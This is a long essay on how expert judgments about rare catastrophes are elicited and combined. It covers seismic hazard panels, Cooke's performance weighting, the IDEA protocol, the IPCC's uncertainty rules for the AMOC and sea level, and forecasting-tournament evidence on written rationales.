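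Livermore changed several other things at the same time. It replaced questionnaires with interviews, showed the experts curves drawn from past earthquakes and from their own earlier answers, and checked their new answers against the historical record. The ground-motion experts attended a workshop on recent research, and AE5 changed his model. Livermore also pooled the ground-motion estimates in a new way, though Sobel reports that this did not change the results.

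*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the experts still had little discussion with one another. The fall in the estimates is therefore good evidence for asking experts about quantities they can compare with data and showing them what their answers imply, but weak evidence about the effect of giving reasons.

### Making experts judge rival models

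In 1993 the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), made up of Budnitz and six colleagues, to recommend a better procedure for seismic hazard studies. The committee concluded that differences between such studies came mainly from how analysts had gathered and combined the experts' judgments. Its guidance describes four levels of study, from the simplest, in which one analyst reviews the literature, to the most demanding, in which a facilitator leads a panel of experts through a series of workshops.

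In those workshops, scientists who favour a model must explain it and defend it against questions. Panel members must evaluate all the models, including any of their own. Each member first gives a personal judgment, with its uncertainty, and then estimates the range of views that well-informed scientists in general would hold. The facilitator combines the answers, and independent reviewers check the process.

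The committee tested some of these ideas with ground-motion experts. Even after thorough discussion, the experts disagreed about which single model to use. But when Budnitz and colleagues asked them to spread weights across all the models, their weights were very similar, so much of the apparent disagreement came from making them choose. Panels on other rare catastrophes might also show less disagreement if researchers asked them how much weight each theory deserves.

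Under this procedure, experts' reasons can directly affect the final number. Budnitz and colleagues opposed always weighting experts equally, because one outlier can then determine the result. They would let the facilitator give an outlier less weight if logic and data do not support it. In the example with five experts, excluding the highest estimate would cut the mean by a factor of about 21, so the facilitator's opinion of one expert's argument could affect the result more than anything the other four wrote.

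The National Research Council's review credited the committee with a way to get stable results, which are not necessarily accurate. It also reported that allowing for differences in elicitation had already reduced the gap between the Livermore and EPRI estimates to small factors. But the experts had agreed before the science was settled, and the estimates later rose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been using 1 in 100,000 as the typical annual chance that shaking would exceed what a plant's design allowed for. Preliminary results from the US Geological Survey in 2004 raised the figure for 29 plants to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion models.

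Outcomes will not settle the matter soon, because even at the higher figure, only one such event would be expected across all 29 plants in about 530 years.

### Scoring experts on test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, weights experts' estimates using their past answers instead of their arguments. Analysts have used it to assess volcanic hazards, food-borne disease and ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise. Experts may still have to record their reasons, but the reasons do not affect the weights.

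*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the method. Each expert first answers test questions whose answers the analyst knows, then the questions of interest. For each test question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. In the expert's judgment, the truth should have a 5% chance of lying below the low value, 50% below the middle value and 95% below the high value. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If an expert is well calibrated, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to 20 test questions should fall in the four ranges, from lowest to highest.

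The calibration score measures how surprising the actual counts would be if the expert were perfectly calibrated. If s is the share of true answers in each range and p the share expected, the analyst calculates

T = 2N Σ s ln(s/p)

for N questions. The score is the probability that chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated expert a T at least this large, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

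More precise estimates get a higher information score. For each question, the analyst takes a span wide enough to hold every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score is Σ p ln(p/r), summed over the expert's four ranges and averaged over all questions, where p is the probability assigned to a range and r is the fraction of the span that the range takes up.

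Suppose experts A, B and C answer 20 test questions. The range between each expert's low and high answers covers the middle half of the span for A, a quarter of it for B and a tenth for C.

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.228 | 47% |
| B | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.253 | 53% |
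| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.76 | 0.011 | 0% |

The weights are proportional to the products, except that experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get zero weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. Here the cut-off is 0.05, which excludes C.

Now suppose that A's answers imply a 0.1% chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, B's imply 0.5% and C's imply 3%. Equal weights give an average of 1.2%, while Cooke's weights give 0.31%. Switching to Cooke's weights cuts the estimate by about three quarters, although nobody has changed their mind or looked at C's reasons.

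Some evidence suggests that the scores track real knowledge. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Goossens gave technical questions to teachers and students at a training institution. The teachers did significantly better on both scores. Cooke and Goossens also used 45 studies to compare performance weights with equal weights and with relying on the best expert alone. But they scored each method on the same questions they had used to set the weights, which favoured performance weights.

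A fairer test sets the weights using some of the questions and scores the combined forecasts on the rest. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies as showing that weighting experts by their performance can further improve group judgments. But even a test on held-back questions can't show that experts' skill carries over to a catastrophe with no precedent.

The small number of questions is another weakness. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

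Questions whose answers share a cause provide even less evidence than their number suggests. If a panel estimates oil prices in several countries and a war raises them all, a well-calibrated expert can miss every one for the same reason. Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 test questions in three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations of such questions, the usual calibration test rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

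### Discussion before the final estimate

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private estimates with an exchange of reasons. Experts first study the questions and answer alone. They then see everyone's answers and discuss the evidence and what the questions mean, but they do not have to agree. Finally, they give a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the results. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* recommends removing names from the charts of first answers so that seniority carries less weight.

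In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 questions about the near future of Australia's Great Barrier Reef, including its water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups, which exchanged comments by email for ten days. Fifty-eight completed the second round, and 13 questions produced usable answers.

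Most people changed few of their best estimates; the median was three. Of the 44 who changed any, 36 became more accurate overall and eight became less accurate. The groups' averages improved less. Among people who stayed for both rounds, six of the eight groups became more accurate, but when a group's best estimate changed, it moved closer to the truth only about 52% of the time. Calibration also improved, as ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards.

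Some of the largest improvements came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant answered 60 to the question about starfish density, then realised the mistake during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. A similar confusion about a catastrophe, such as mixing up the risk per year with the risk per century, could move an estimate by a factor of 100, and asking for reasons is an easy way to catch it.

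Hemming and colleagues had no control group that revised without discussion, so some of the gain might have come from considering the questions a second time, as can happen in Delphi studies. Other uses of the protocol provide evidence only that experts agreed more after discussion. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* reports that answers from experts on African wildlife varied less after discussion for 85% of vertebrate scores and 88% of plant scores. The correct answers were unknown, so no one could check whether the experts had become more accurate.

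### Giving more weight to better reasons

The repliCATS project adapted IDEA to predict whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure* explains that participants have to justify their first estimates before they see anyone else's. As a result, the project collected many probabilities with written reasons.

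The process was good at predicting whether claims would replicate. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (2023) reports that the process classified 84% of claims correctly in a validation study. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023) reports that participants made more accurate predictions when they could learn from one another, and that their accuracy matched the best earlier results from prediction markets.

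The project also tried to weight people's estimates by the quality of their written reasoning. This is attractive for rare catastrophes because it doesn't require test questions. But the accuracy figures above describe the process as a whole, so they don't show whether the weighting helped.

The combined estimate depends heavily on how the analyst measures the quality of experts' reasons. A simple rule would weight each expert by the number of distinct reasons they give. If A, B and C give two, three and five reasons for their pandemic estimates, the combined probability is 1.7%, more than five times the figure from Cooke's weights. C gets the most weight despite doing worst on the test questions. C may know more about pandemics than the others, or may be overconfident and good at thinking of arguments.

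### Test scores or arguments?

Researchers who prefer measured performance can argue that people are bad at identifying good judges by other means. In Hemming and colleagues' experiment, neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy, and people recommended by their peers as experts did not perform detectably better than those recommended as novices. Written reasons might also mislead a facilitator, since a fluent argument can be wrong. A facilitator who decides that C's argument is weak is making another expert judgment, usually without a record of making such judgments well.

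Budnitz and colleagues, by contrast, argued that mathematical formulas could not yet account for everything that matters when combining experts' judgments. An analyst can't learn from a score that two experts rely on the same flawed dataset, or that C has seen an unpublished report of a laboratory accident. Because facilitators can also make mistakes, Budnitz and colleagues wanted the panel and independent reviewers to examine the facilitator's work. Supporters of test scores could fairly reply that reviewers can share the panel's mistakes, as the later rise in the earthquake estimates suggests.

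Test questions and written reasons can be used together because they reveal different errors. Test questions are good at identifying experts whose ordinary ranges are too narrow, a problem that may never show in their arguments. Written reasons can reveal a misread question, an impossible combination of assumptions or missing evidence. An analyst could show C the poor test results, ask for the evidence behind the 3%, and let the panel examine it before deciding what weight C deserves.

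Test scores are less trustworthy for rare catastrophes than for other events, because the test questions are rarely about events as rare as the target. In Cooke's standard questions, experts give no percentiles more extreme than the 5th and 95th. Asking for more extreme ones would not help much, since distinguishing a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk takes hundreds of independent trials, far more than a 20-question test provides.

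## Do the IPCC's rules on justification change what it says about extreme outcomes?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, asks its authors to back each important finding with a written account of the evidence. This rule probably leads them to say less about extreme outcomes than many climate scientists say in private interviews. In the IPCC's 2007 report, the authors who assessed the Atlantic Ocean's circulation and the polar ice sheets relied on what models could reproduce and gave little or no weight to dangers missing from the models. These two cases show an association and a plausible mechanism, but they don't show that the rule caused the milder statements, because no controlled comparison has had two teams assess the same evidence under different rules.

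### What authors have to write down

Teams of scientists write each chapter of an IPCC report and have to agree on the text. Unlike Cooke's method, this process doesn't weight their opinions by test scores. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave the teams two scales for describing how sure they are. The first turns probabilities into words.

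| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The second scale describes confidence in a finding, in five levels from "very low" to "very high". Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and stronger evidence or higher agreement supports more confidence. Confidence is separate from probability, so a team can have high confidence that an event has only a 5% chance of happening.

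Whichever scale they use, IPCC authors must also provide a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind the finding. The whole team has to accept this rationale, and it has to cite evidence that other people can inspect. An expert answering a survey alone can write "I don't trust the models" and give a number, but an IPCC author has to persuade colleagues and explain the distrust in print.

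The likelihood scale hardly distinguishes one rare catastrophe from another. The Shuttle engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 would both count as "exceptionally unlikely". But Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors to give a probability or range instead of a phrase when they had enough information.

But the rules also discourage authors from giving an event's probability unless their confidence is high or very high. If scientists know little about the processes involved, authors should describe only the evidence and the level of agreement. This keeps falsely precise numbers out of the reports. It also means that a catastrophe may get no number because scientists understand it poorly, even though that poor understanding is one reason to worry about it.

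Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged IPCC authors to report on the tails of distributions, in words if necessary, because unlikely outcomes can do great harm. They allowed low-confidence findings on matters of major concern if authors explained why they were including them. They also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that each author privately write down an assessment before the discussion. If teams published those assessments, readers could see how much the discussion had changed the authors' views.

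### The Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Its collapse could make parts of northern Europe several degrees colder.

Working Group I of the IPCC (2007), which covers the physical science, judged it "very unlikely" that the circulation would undergo a large abrupt transition this century. It cited climate models, which on average showed the circulation weakening by 25% by 2100, with a range from almost no change to more than 50%. None showed a collapse by then. The group thought it too early to judge the risk after 2100.

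Working Group II of the IPCC (2007), which covers impacts, described a wider range of evidence in its own volume. It said confidence in the model result was hard to assess because the runs covered only some of the uncertainties. Results from simpler models, which can cover more of them, suggested the risk might be higher. Estimates from expert elicitation studies, which Working Group I had not assessed, varied widely, and some gave a substantial chance of triggering a major change this century.

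Model runs without a collapse can't establish a probability below 10% by themselves. If 11 independent models each had a 10% chance of showing a collapse, there would be about a 31% chance that none of them did. Real models share many assumptions, so 11 of them provide less evidence than 11 independent models would. The "very unlikely" rating therefore depended partly on the authors' trust in the models.

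Climate scientists who answered in private trusted the models less. For *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2007), Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues interviewed 12 leading researchers individually in 2004, usually for five to seven hours each. They asked for the probability that the circulation would collapse, or that its collapse would become inevitable, by 2100, given various amounts of warming since 2000. Three experts considered this impossible, eight gave it some probability and one did not answer. The last column of the table shows the lowest average that fits the answers.

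| Warming by 2100 | Experts' probabilities of collapse | Lowest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | Four said at least 5% | 2% |
| 4°C | Three said at least 40% | 11% |
| 6°C | Two said 90%, two more at least 50%, another two at least 10% | 27% |

For comparison, Zickfeld and colleagues cite a study that ran 11 climate models with four times the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide. The Atlantic overturning circulation did not collapse in any of them within 140 years. They explain that the experts made their own judgments of the models' skill and also used other evidence. Many experts rated the models poorly on small-scale processes such as mixing, and the simulations left out ice discharge from Greenland.

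A simple calculation shows how much this allowance matters. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the models include everything important, in which case there will be no collapse. If the models are missing something, the expert puts the chance of collapse at 30%. The overall probability is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%,

which counts as "very unlikely". If the expert's trust in the models falls from 80% to 60%, the answer rises to 12% and the phrase no longer fits. In a traceable account, an author can cite the model runs but has much less to cite for the 80% or the 60%. A team that can't agree on how far to distrust the models may end up reporting what the models show.

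The interviews don't directly contradict the IPCC's finding, though. The experts' probabilities each assumed a specific amount of warming, and the IPCC's did not. If 2, 4 and 6 degrees of warming were equally likely, the lowest averages in the table would give an overall probability of about 13%. If those warming levels had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the result would be about 7%, which is within the IPCC's "very unlikely" range. The interview question also counted a collapse that had not happened by 2100 but had become inevitable by then.

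Private interviews aren't a neutral baseline either. To counter overconfidence, Zickfeld and colleagues asked experts for extreme values first, then asked them to consider conditions that might widen their ranges. The explanation effect could have inflated the experts' estimates instead.

Even a long interview can leave a poor record of an expert's reasons. Two experts gave rather low probabilities that the circulation would have collapsed by 2100, but higher ones when the question also counted a collapse that had become inevitable by then. The answers are compatible if a collapse takes a long time. When Zickfeld and colleagues asked one of the experts to clarify, he could not easily reconstruct his thinking.

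A larger survey, *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009), let experts give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. Forty-three scientists did so for one or more of five major changes, including a near-shutdown of the Atlantic circulation and the loss of the Greenland ice sheet. Most of those who assessed the circulation put their lower probability of a near-shutdown at 10% or above if warming exceeds 4°C by 2200. From the lower probabilities, Kriegler and colleagues calculated at least a 16% chance of triggering one or more of the five changes with 2 to 4°C of warming, and at least a 56% chance with more than 4°C.

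The experts were far from sure, and about a third of their ranges spanned at least 50 percentage points. Participation was voluntary, so worried scientists may have been more willing to take part. Nine of the 52 participants declined to give any probabilities. The survey also covered the period to 2200, a century beyond the IPCC's finding. But it let scientists express both doubt and concern, which they can't do with a single phrase such as "very unlikely".

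Some of the same people worked under both sets of rules. Thomas Stocker was one of Zickfeld's 12 experts and a co-author of the IPCC's 2007 chapter on climate projections. He and Kriegler later helped write the 2010 guidance. Zickfeld and colleagues kept individual answers anonymous, so readers can't compare Stocker's answers with the chapter he co-wrote.

Scientists still disagree about the risk of a collapse. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) contrasts its statistical warning with IPCC assessments that a full collapse this century is unlikely. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) produced a collapse in a complex climate model by adding fresh water, used it to identify a warning sign, and concluded that the real circulation is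 on the way to a tipping point. But according to *Key drivers of large scale changes*, a 2025 review, the main climate models still generally show no collapse before 2100, and early warning methods need several decades of data to work reliably.

Estimates of how much warming would cause an AMOC collapse still vary widely. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* cites a central figure of 4°C and a range from 1.4 to 8°C, and adds that the speed of change may matter as well as the amount. The IPCC is still preparing its next assessment and has scheduled expert review of the first draft of Working Group I's report for August to October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

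### The ice sheets and sea level

The IPCC's 2007 report left most of the effect of fast-moving ice out of its numbers. If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, the sea would rise by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few thousand years. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reports that satellites and field studies showed parts of the sheet changing much faster than the models predicted.

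The IPCC added up the parts of sea-level rise it could calculate reasonably well, such as the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers, and assumed that the flow of the ice sheets would stay much as it was. It projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a written warning about what this excluded. Soon afterwards, some scientists published estimates as high as two metres. The IPCC could have used the models anyway and listed their faults, presented several rough estimates (although much of that work had not yet passed peer review), or called its projection a probable lower bound.

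Leaving out a danger because nobody can document its size has the same effect on the total as setting it to zero. Suppose a panel has good records of natural outbreaks and puts the chance that one will kill a tenth of humanity at 0.05%. For such a pandemic caused by a laboratory accident or deliberate attack, its members can say only that the chance is between 0.01% and 1%. If they report only the documented part, readers see 0.05%, although the panel's beliefs imply a total between 0.06% and about 1.05%.

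The IPCC could have called its sea-level figures a lower bound without producing a new number or reaching agreement about the ice. In interviews with Brysse and colleagues, several IPCC authors defended the choice as the best judgment possible with the information they had. Brysse and colleagues accept that this may be true, but think it equally plausible that the authors were too cautious. In its later Sixth Assessment, the IPCC showed the danger of fast ice loss without claiming to understand it, by publishing separate low-confidence projections that included it.

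The 2007 decision had other causes besides the demand for documented evidence. In *The rapid disintegration of projections*, a study of the decision, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) attribute the lack of a West Antarctic projection partly to new information and partly to how the IPCC chose people for the writing groups and how those people worked together. A different team might have decided differently under the same rules.

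Both 2007 cases also came before the 2010 guidance, when authors worked under an earlier note on dealing with uncertainty consistently (IPCC 2005). The cases are better evidence about the IPCC's general practice of seeking documented consensus than about any particular wording of the rules.

### The charge of understatement

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, so policymakers focus on that number and hear too little about extreme possibilities, which a consensus may leave out or play down. Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought that now that governments had accepted the basic science, a full account of the uncertainty mattered more than further agreement.

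Brysse and colleagues proposed that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". They think scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and that fear of public attack adds to this caution. They suspect the effect is stronger when scientists have to agree as a group than when they work individually, which would make it a particular problem for the IPCC.

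They support this with past projections. In 2001, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted. But the IPCC's first report projected more warming and more sea-level rise than occurred. These comparisons mostly concern trends over a decade or two, so they provide little evidence about whether the IPCC gave the right probability to a collapse.

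Brysse and colleagues' interviews provide more direct evidence. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were more pessimistic than those in the IPCC's report. The chemist Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC assessments, thought that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. If they are right, the published text differed from what the authors believed. But these are two people's impressions, and nobody recorded the authors' private estimates at the time.

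*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter published in immediate reply to Oppenheimer and colleagues, called several of their statements misleading. It also objected to their suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led Working Group I to understate the risk of large sea-level rise.

In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) rejects the idea that scientists hold back because they fear seeming dramatic. He cites researchers who confidently predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, and others who predicted global cooling in 2008. He says critics objected to the weak physics and would have done so whatever the predictions were. He adds that a claim isn't plausible just because it is in a peer-reviewed paper, and that assessments usually summarize the research more robustly, though they lag it by a few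 years. A rule that demands documented evidence would have kept those failed predictions out of an IPCC report, or at least shown how little support they had.

Schmidt disagrees with Brysse and colleagues about the IPCC less than this suggests, because the IPCC can understate dangers even if none of its authors is timid. Schmidt thinks the cases show a bias towards quantitative over qualitative reasoning, not a fear of drama. That bias is enough to produce understatement when the danger lies in what nobody can quantify. In a comment on Schmidt's article, the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, who was both an author and one of the experts in Zickfeld's study, added that consensus writing plausibly favours the lowest common denominator.

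If the mechanism is a preference for what people can quantify, it need not always make the future look safer. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* notes that most estimates of the cost of cutting emissions came from models that left out how technology responds to economic conditions, because economists understood that process poorly. That omission would tend to make climate policy look more expensive than it is. So the direction of the bias depends on whether the missing process would make things worse or better. In 2007, scientists mostly worried that the missing ice-sheet processes would make things worse.

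The IPCC has also given stark warnings when its authors used broader judgment. Kriegler and colleagues found that their experts' answers broadly supported the IPCC's qualitative description, in 2001, of a high risk of large-scale disruption to the climate system above 4°C of warming. Private and published views seem to differ mainly when authors have to attach a probability to a particular event.

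An episode outside the IPCC shows how a written condition can protect an alarming forecast. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused them of raising a false alarm. In response, NASA promised to wait for "a complete story" before issuing another press release. Brysse and colleagues see this as an example of the pressure on scientists to be cautious, while Schmidt draws the lesson that scientists should state what a prediction depends on. The NASA scientists could have said that a hole was likely if the cold lasted. In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, Arctic ozone fell to the lowest level on record.

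### What readers make of the words

Even a well-supported finding can mislead readers who interpret its wording differently from its authors. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned that people's reading of a likelihood term may depend on how serious the outcome is, so "very unlikely" may suggest one probability for a wet summer and another for the collapse of an ocean current. They also noted that people find a 10% chance of dying worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and advised authors to consider giving both figures.

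The width of the categories adds to the problem. One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 9% and another 0.9%, and both are within the official range. Their estimates of the expected harm from a catastrophe would then differ tenfold without either reader knowing it.

Press releases can also omit the qualifications attached to a probability. Kriegler and colleagues gave 16% as the lowest probability consistent with cautious assumptions about their experts' views. *The odds of tipping* (2009), a press release from Kriegler's institute, PIK, reported this as a "one in six chance", without the words "at least". It also opened with a chance of more than 50% if warming continued "at the current rate", although the calculation assumed more than 4°C of warming.

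Authors have used the scales differently too. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), Working Group I mostly used likelihood in 2007, while Working Group II mixed likelihood with confidence. That year, Working Group I judged an abrupt change in the Atlantic circulation this century "very unlikely", and Working Group II reported low confidence in how much climate change it would take to cause one. Both statements can be true, even though the first sounds reassuring and the second sounds like a warning.

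The 2010 guidance was meant to fix such inconsistencies, but it is still difficult to apply. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, address this difficulty for research on climate policy in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*.

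## Are well-explained forecasts more accurate?

Forecasting tournaments can test accuracy directly, because their questions resolve within months. Tournament forecasters who cite similar past cases and weigh opposing considerations tend to be more accurate, but that doesn't mean writing an explanation improves a forecast. When researchers judged forecasters on their explanations instead of their results, the explanations were more persuasive and the forecasts were less accurate. Nearly all of this evidence concerns events much more likely than a catastrophe.

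### What accurate forecasters write

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which teams competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its forecasters could write a rationale for each probability, giving researchers tens of thousands of rationales for forecasts with known outcomes.

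In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues used software to look for what the best forecasters' rationales had in common. One program estimated whether a rationale used a comparison class, a set of similar cases that shows how often such events happen. For example, IARPA asked in 2019 whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another began to use a comparison class, noting that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. The program's scores correlated at 0.52 with human ratings, so they were a rough measure.

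Another program scored two kinds of complexity from 1 to 7. Dialectical complexity is high when a writer weighs conflicting considerations, and elaborative complexity is high when a writer gives many reasons for the same conclusion.

Among 485 online workers in the 2019 tournament, accuracy correlated at 0.20 with dialectical complexity, 0.18 with comparison classes, 0.12 with rationale length and 0.11 with elaborative complexity. In the Good Judgment data, the correlations were 0.28 for dialectical complexity and 0.32 for comparison classes. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between people, and one of 0.20 for 4%. The weaker result for elaborative complexity fits the quiz experiments, in which writing supporting reasons made no difference.

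Forecasters were poor at reporting their own methods. In the last year of the tournament, they could tick a box to report using a comparison class. Ticking the box correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the software's measure of comparison-class use in the same people's rationales.

Rationales can also help people combine forecasts. Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, found that a model that used the written justifications was better at predicting a question's answer, except in the last quarter of the time the question was open. By then, the forecasts alone probably make the answers to many questions clear. Simple and weighted majority votes were also competitive. The study shows that readers can learn from rationales, as Srinivasan and colleagues' model of shared evidence would predict, but it doesn't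 show that writers learn from writing them.

### Why the correlations don't show that writing helps

Good forecasters may simply write good rationales. The Good Judgment data include superforecasters, whom the project had selected for accuracy and put into teams together. In the fourth year, superforecasters averaged 83 words per rationale, compared with 28 for untrained people working alone. Karvetski and colleagues also excluded anyone who had not written rationales of at least ten words for at least ten questions, so they could not compare people who explained their forecasts with people who didn't.

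A bad forecast can also lead to a particular kind of rationale. Some Good Judgment forecasters labelled their explanations by type. The "post-mortem" label was associated with by far the worst scores, probably because people write post-mortems after getting something wrong.

If writing more made people more accurate, conditions that made them write more should also have improved their forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues estimated how several conditions in the Good Judgment tournament affected how much people wrote and how accurate they were. The table gives accuracy in standard deviations, so a gain of 0.18 is a little under a fifth of the typical spread between forecasters on a question.

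| Condition | Extra words per rationale | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Working in a team | 8.5 | 0.18 |
| Training | 15.9 | 0.09 |
| Process accountability | 20.6 | 0.04 |
| Superforecaster status | 25.7 | 0.23 |

Process accountability, which means judging people on their reasoning, added more than twice as many words as teamwork did but improved accuracy less than a quarter as much. The superforecaster figure reflects how the project selected these people as well as anything they did afterwards. The project assigned people to the other conditions at random, so those results are better evidence that length by itself does little to improve accuracy.

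### Training people to reason differently

The project's training changed how people thought about a question. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained control group, though the paper's yearly results range from 6 to 12%.

In the first year, the researchers tested two courses. One taught people to start from comparison classes, average independent estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. The other taught them to question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases, much like the training intelligence analysts already received. The first course improved scores by 10% and the second by 11%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers then merged the courses and later added advice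 on politics, such as finding out who holds power and what rules limit them.

Chang and colleagues illustrate comparison classes with the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. About 13% of the world's countries had such weapons, as did about 17% of countries in the Middle East. An analyst who started from those figures would have needed strong evidence to reach a high probability. US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had the weapons, and investigators found no record that analysts had considered how common such weapons were.

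In the fourth year, 76% of trained forecasters and 75% of the control group submitted explanations, and the two groups wrote almost the same number. They also spent about the same time on forecasting and writing, 3.7 hours a week with training and 4.1 without. The benefit of training therefore came from something other than giving reasons.

Forecasts that trained forecasters explained using what they labelled a comparison class had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.49 for forecasts with explanations from the control group (lower is better). But forecasters chose which questions to answer and which method to use on each. They may have used comparison classes mostly on questions where the past was a good guide, which would make the method look better than it is.

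That is a problem for rare catastrophes, because the past is a poor guide to events without precedent. A forecaster can count missile launches, but the narrowest comparison class for human extinction has no cases. To use a wider class, such as the extinction of other mammals, the forecaster has to argue that humans belong in it, so two experts could both follow the training and still disagree by a factor of a thousand.

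### Judging forecasters on their reasons

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes the largest test of accountability for reasoning, which the project ran in the tournament's fourth year. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to three groups for ten months. Everyone took the training and could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June 2015.

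The outcome group received accuracy scores as questions resolved, and the researchers told them that only accuracy mattered. The process group received a monthly score from 0 to 100 for the quality of their forecasting process, regardless of whether their forecasts turned out right. Half of the score measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. For the other half, about 11 other forecasters, who did not see the probability, rated how useful each rationale was and how well it applied the training. The hybrid group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

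The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored the average using a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, whereas the single-event formula runs from 0 to 1. They also recorded how often a rationale led a reader to change a forecast.

| Group | Brier score | Readings that led to an update |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

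The process group's error was 19% higher than the outcome group's. The hybrid group also did significantly better than the process group. For individuals, the gap between outcome and process was smaller, and on a second measure of accuracy it was not significant. The gap may have been larger for groups because people who followed the same guidelines made similar mistakes, so averaging cancelled fewer of them. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

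Judging people on their reasoning made them more persuasive. About 106 of every 1,000 readings of a process-group rationale led the reader to update, compared with 82 for the outcome group. About 85% of updates made the reader more accurate, and the average improvement was about the same for both groups' rationales. Per 1,000 readings, the process group's rationales therefore led to roughly 90 good updates and 16 bad ones, compared with 70 and 12 for the outcome group. Some readers would have improved anyway, because people who update later usually have more recent news.

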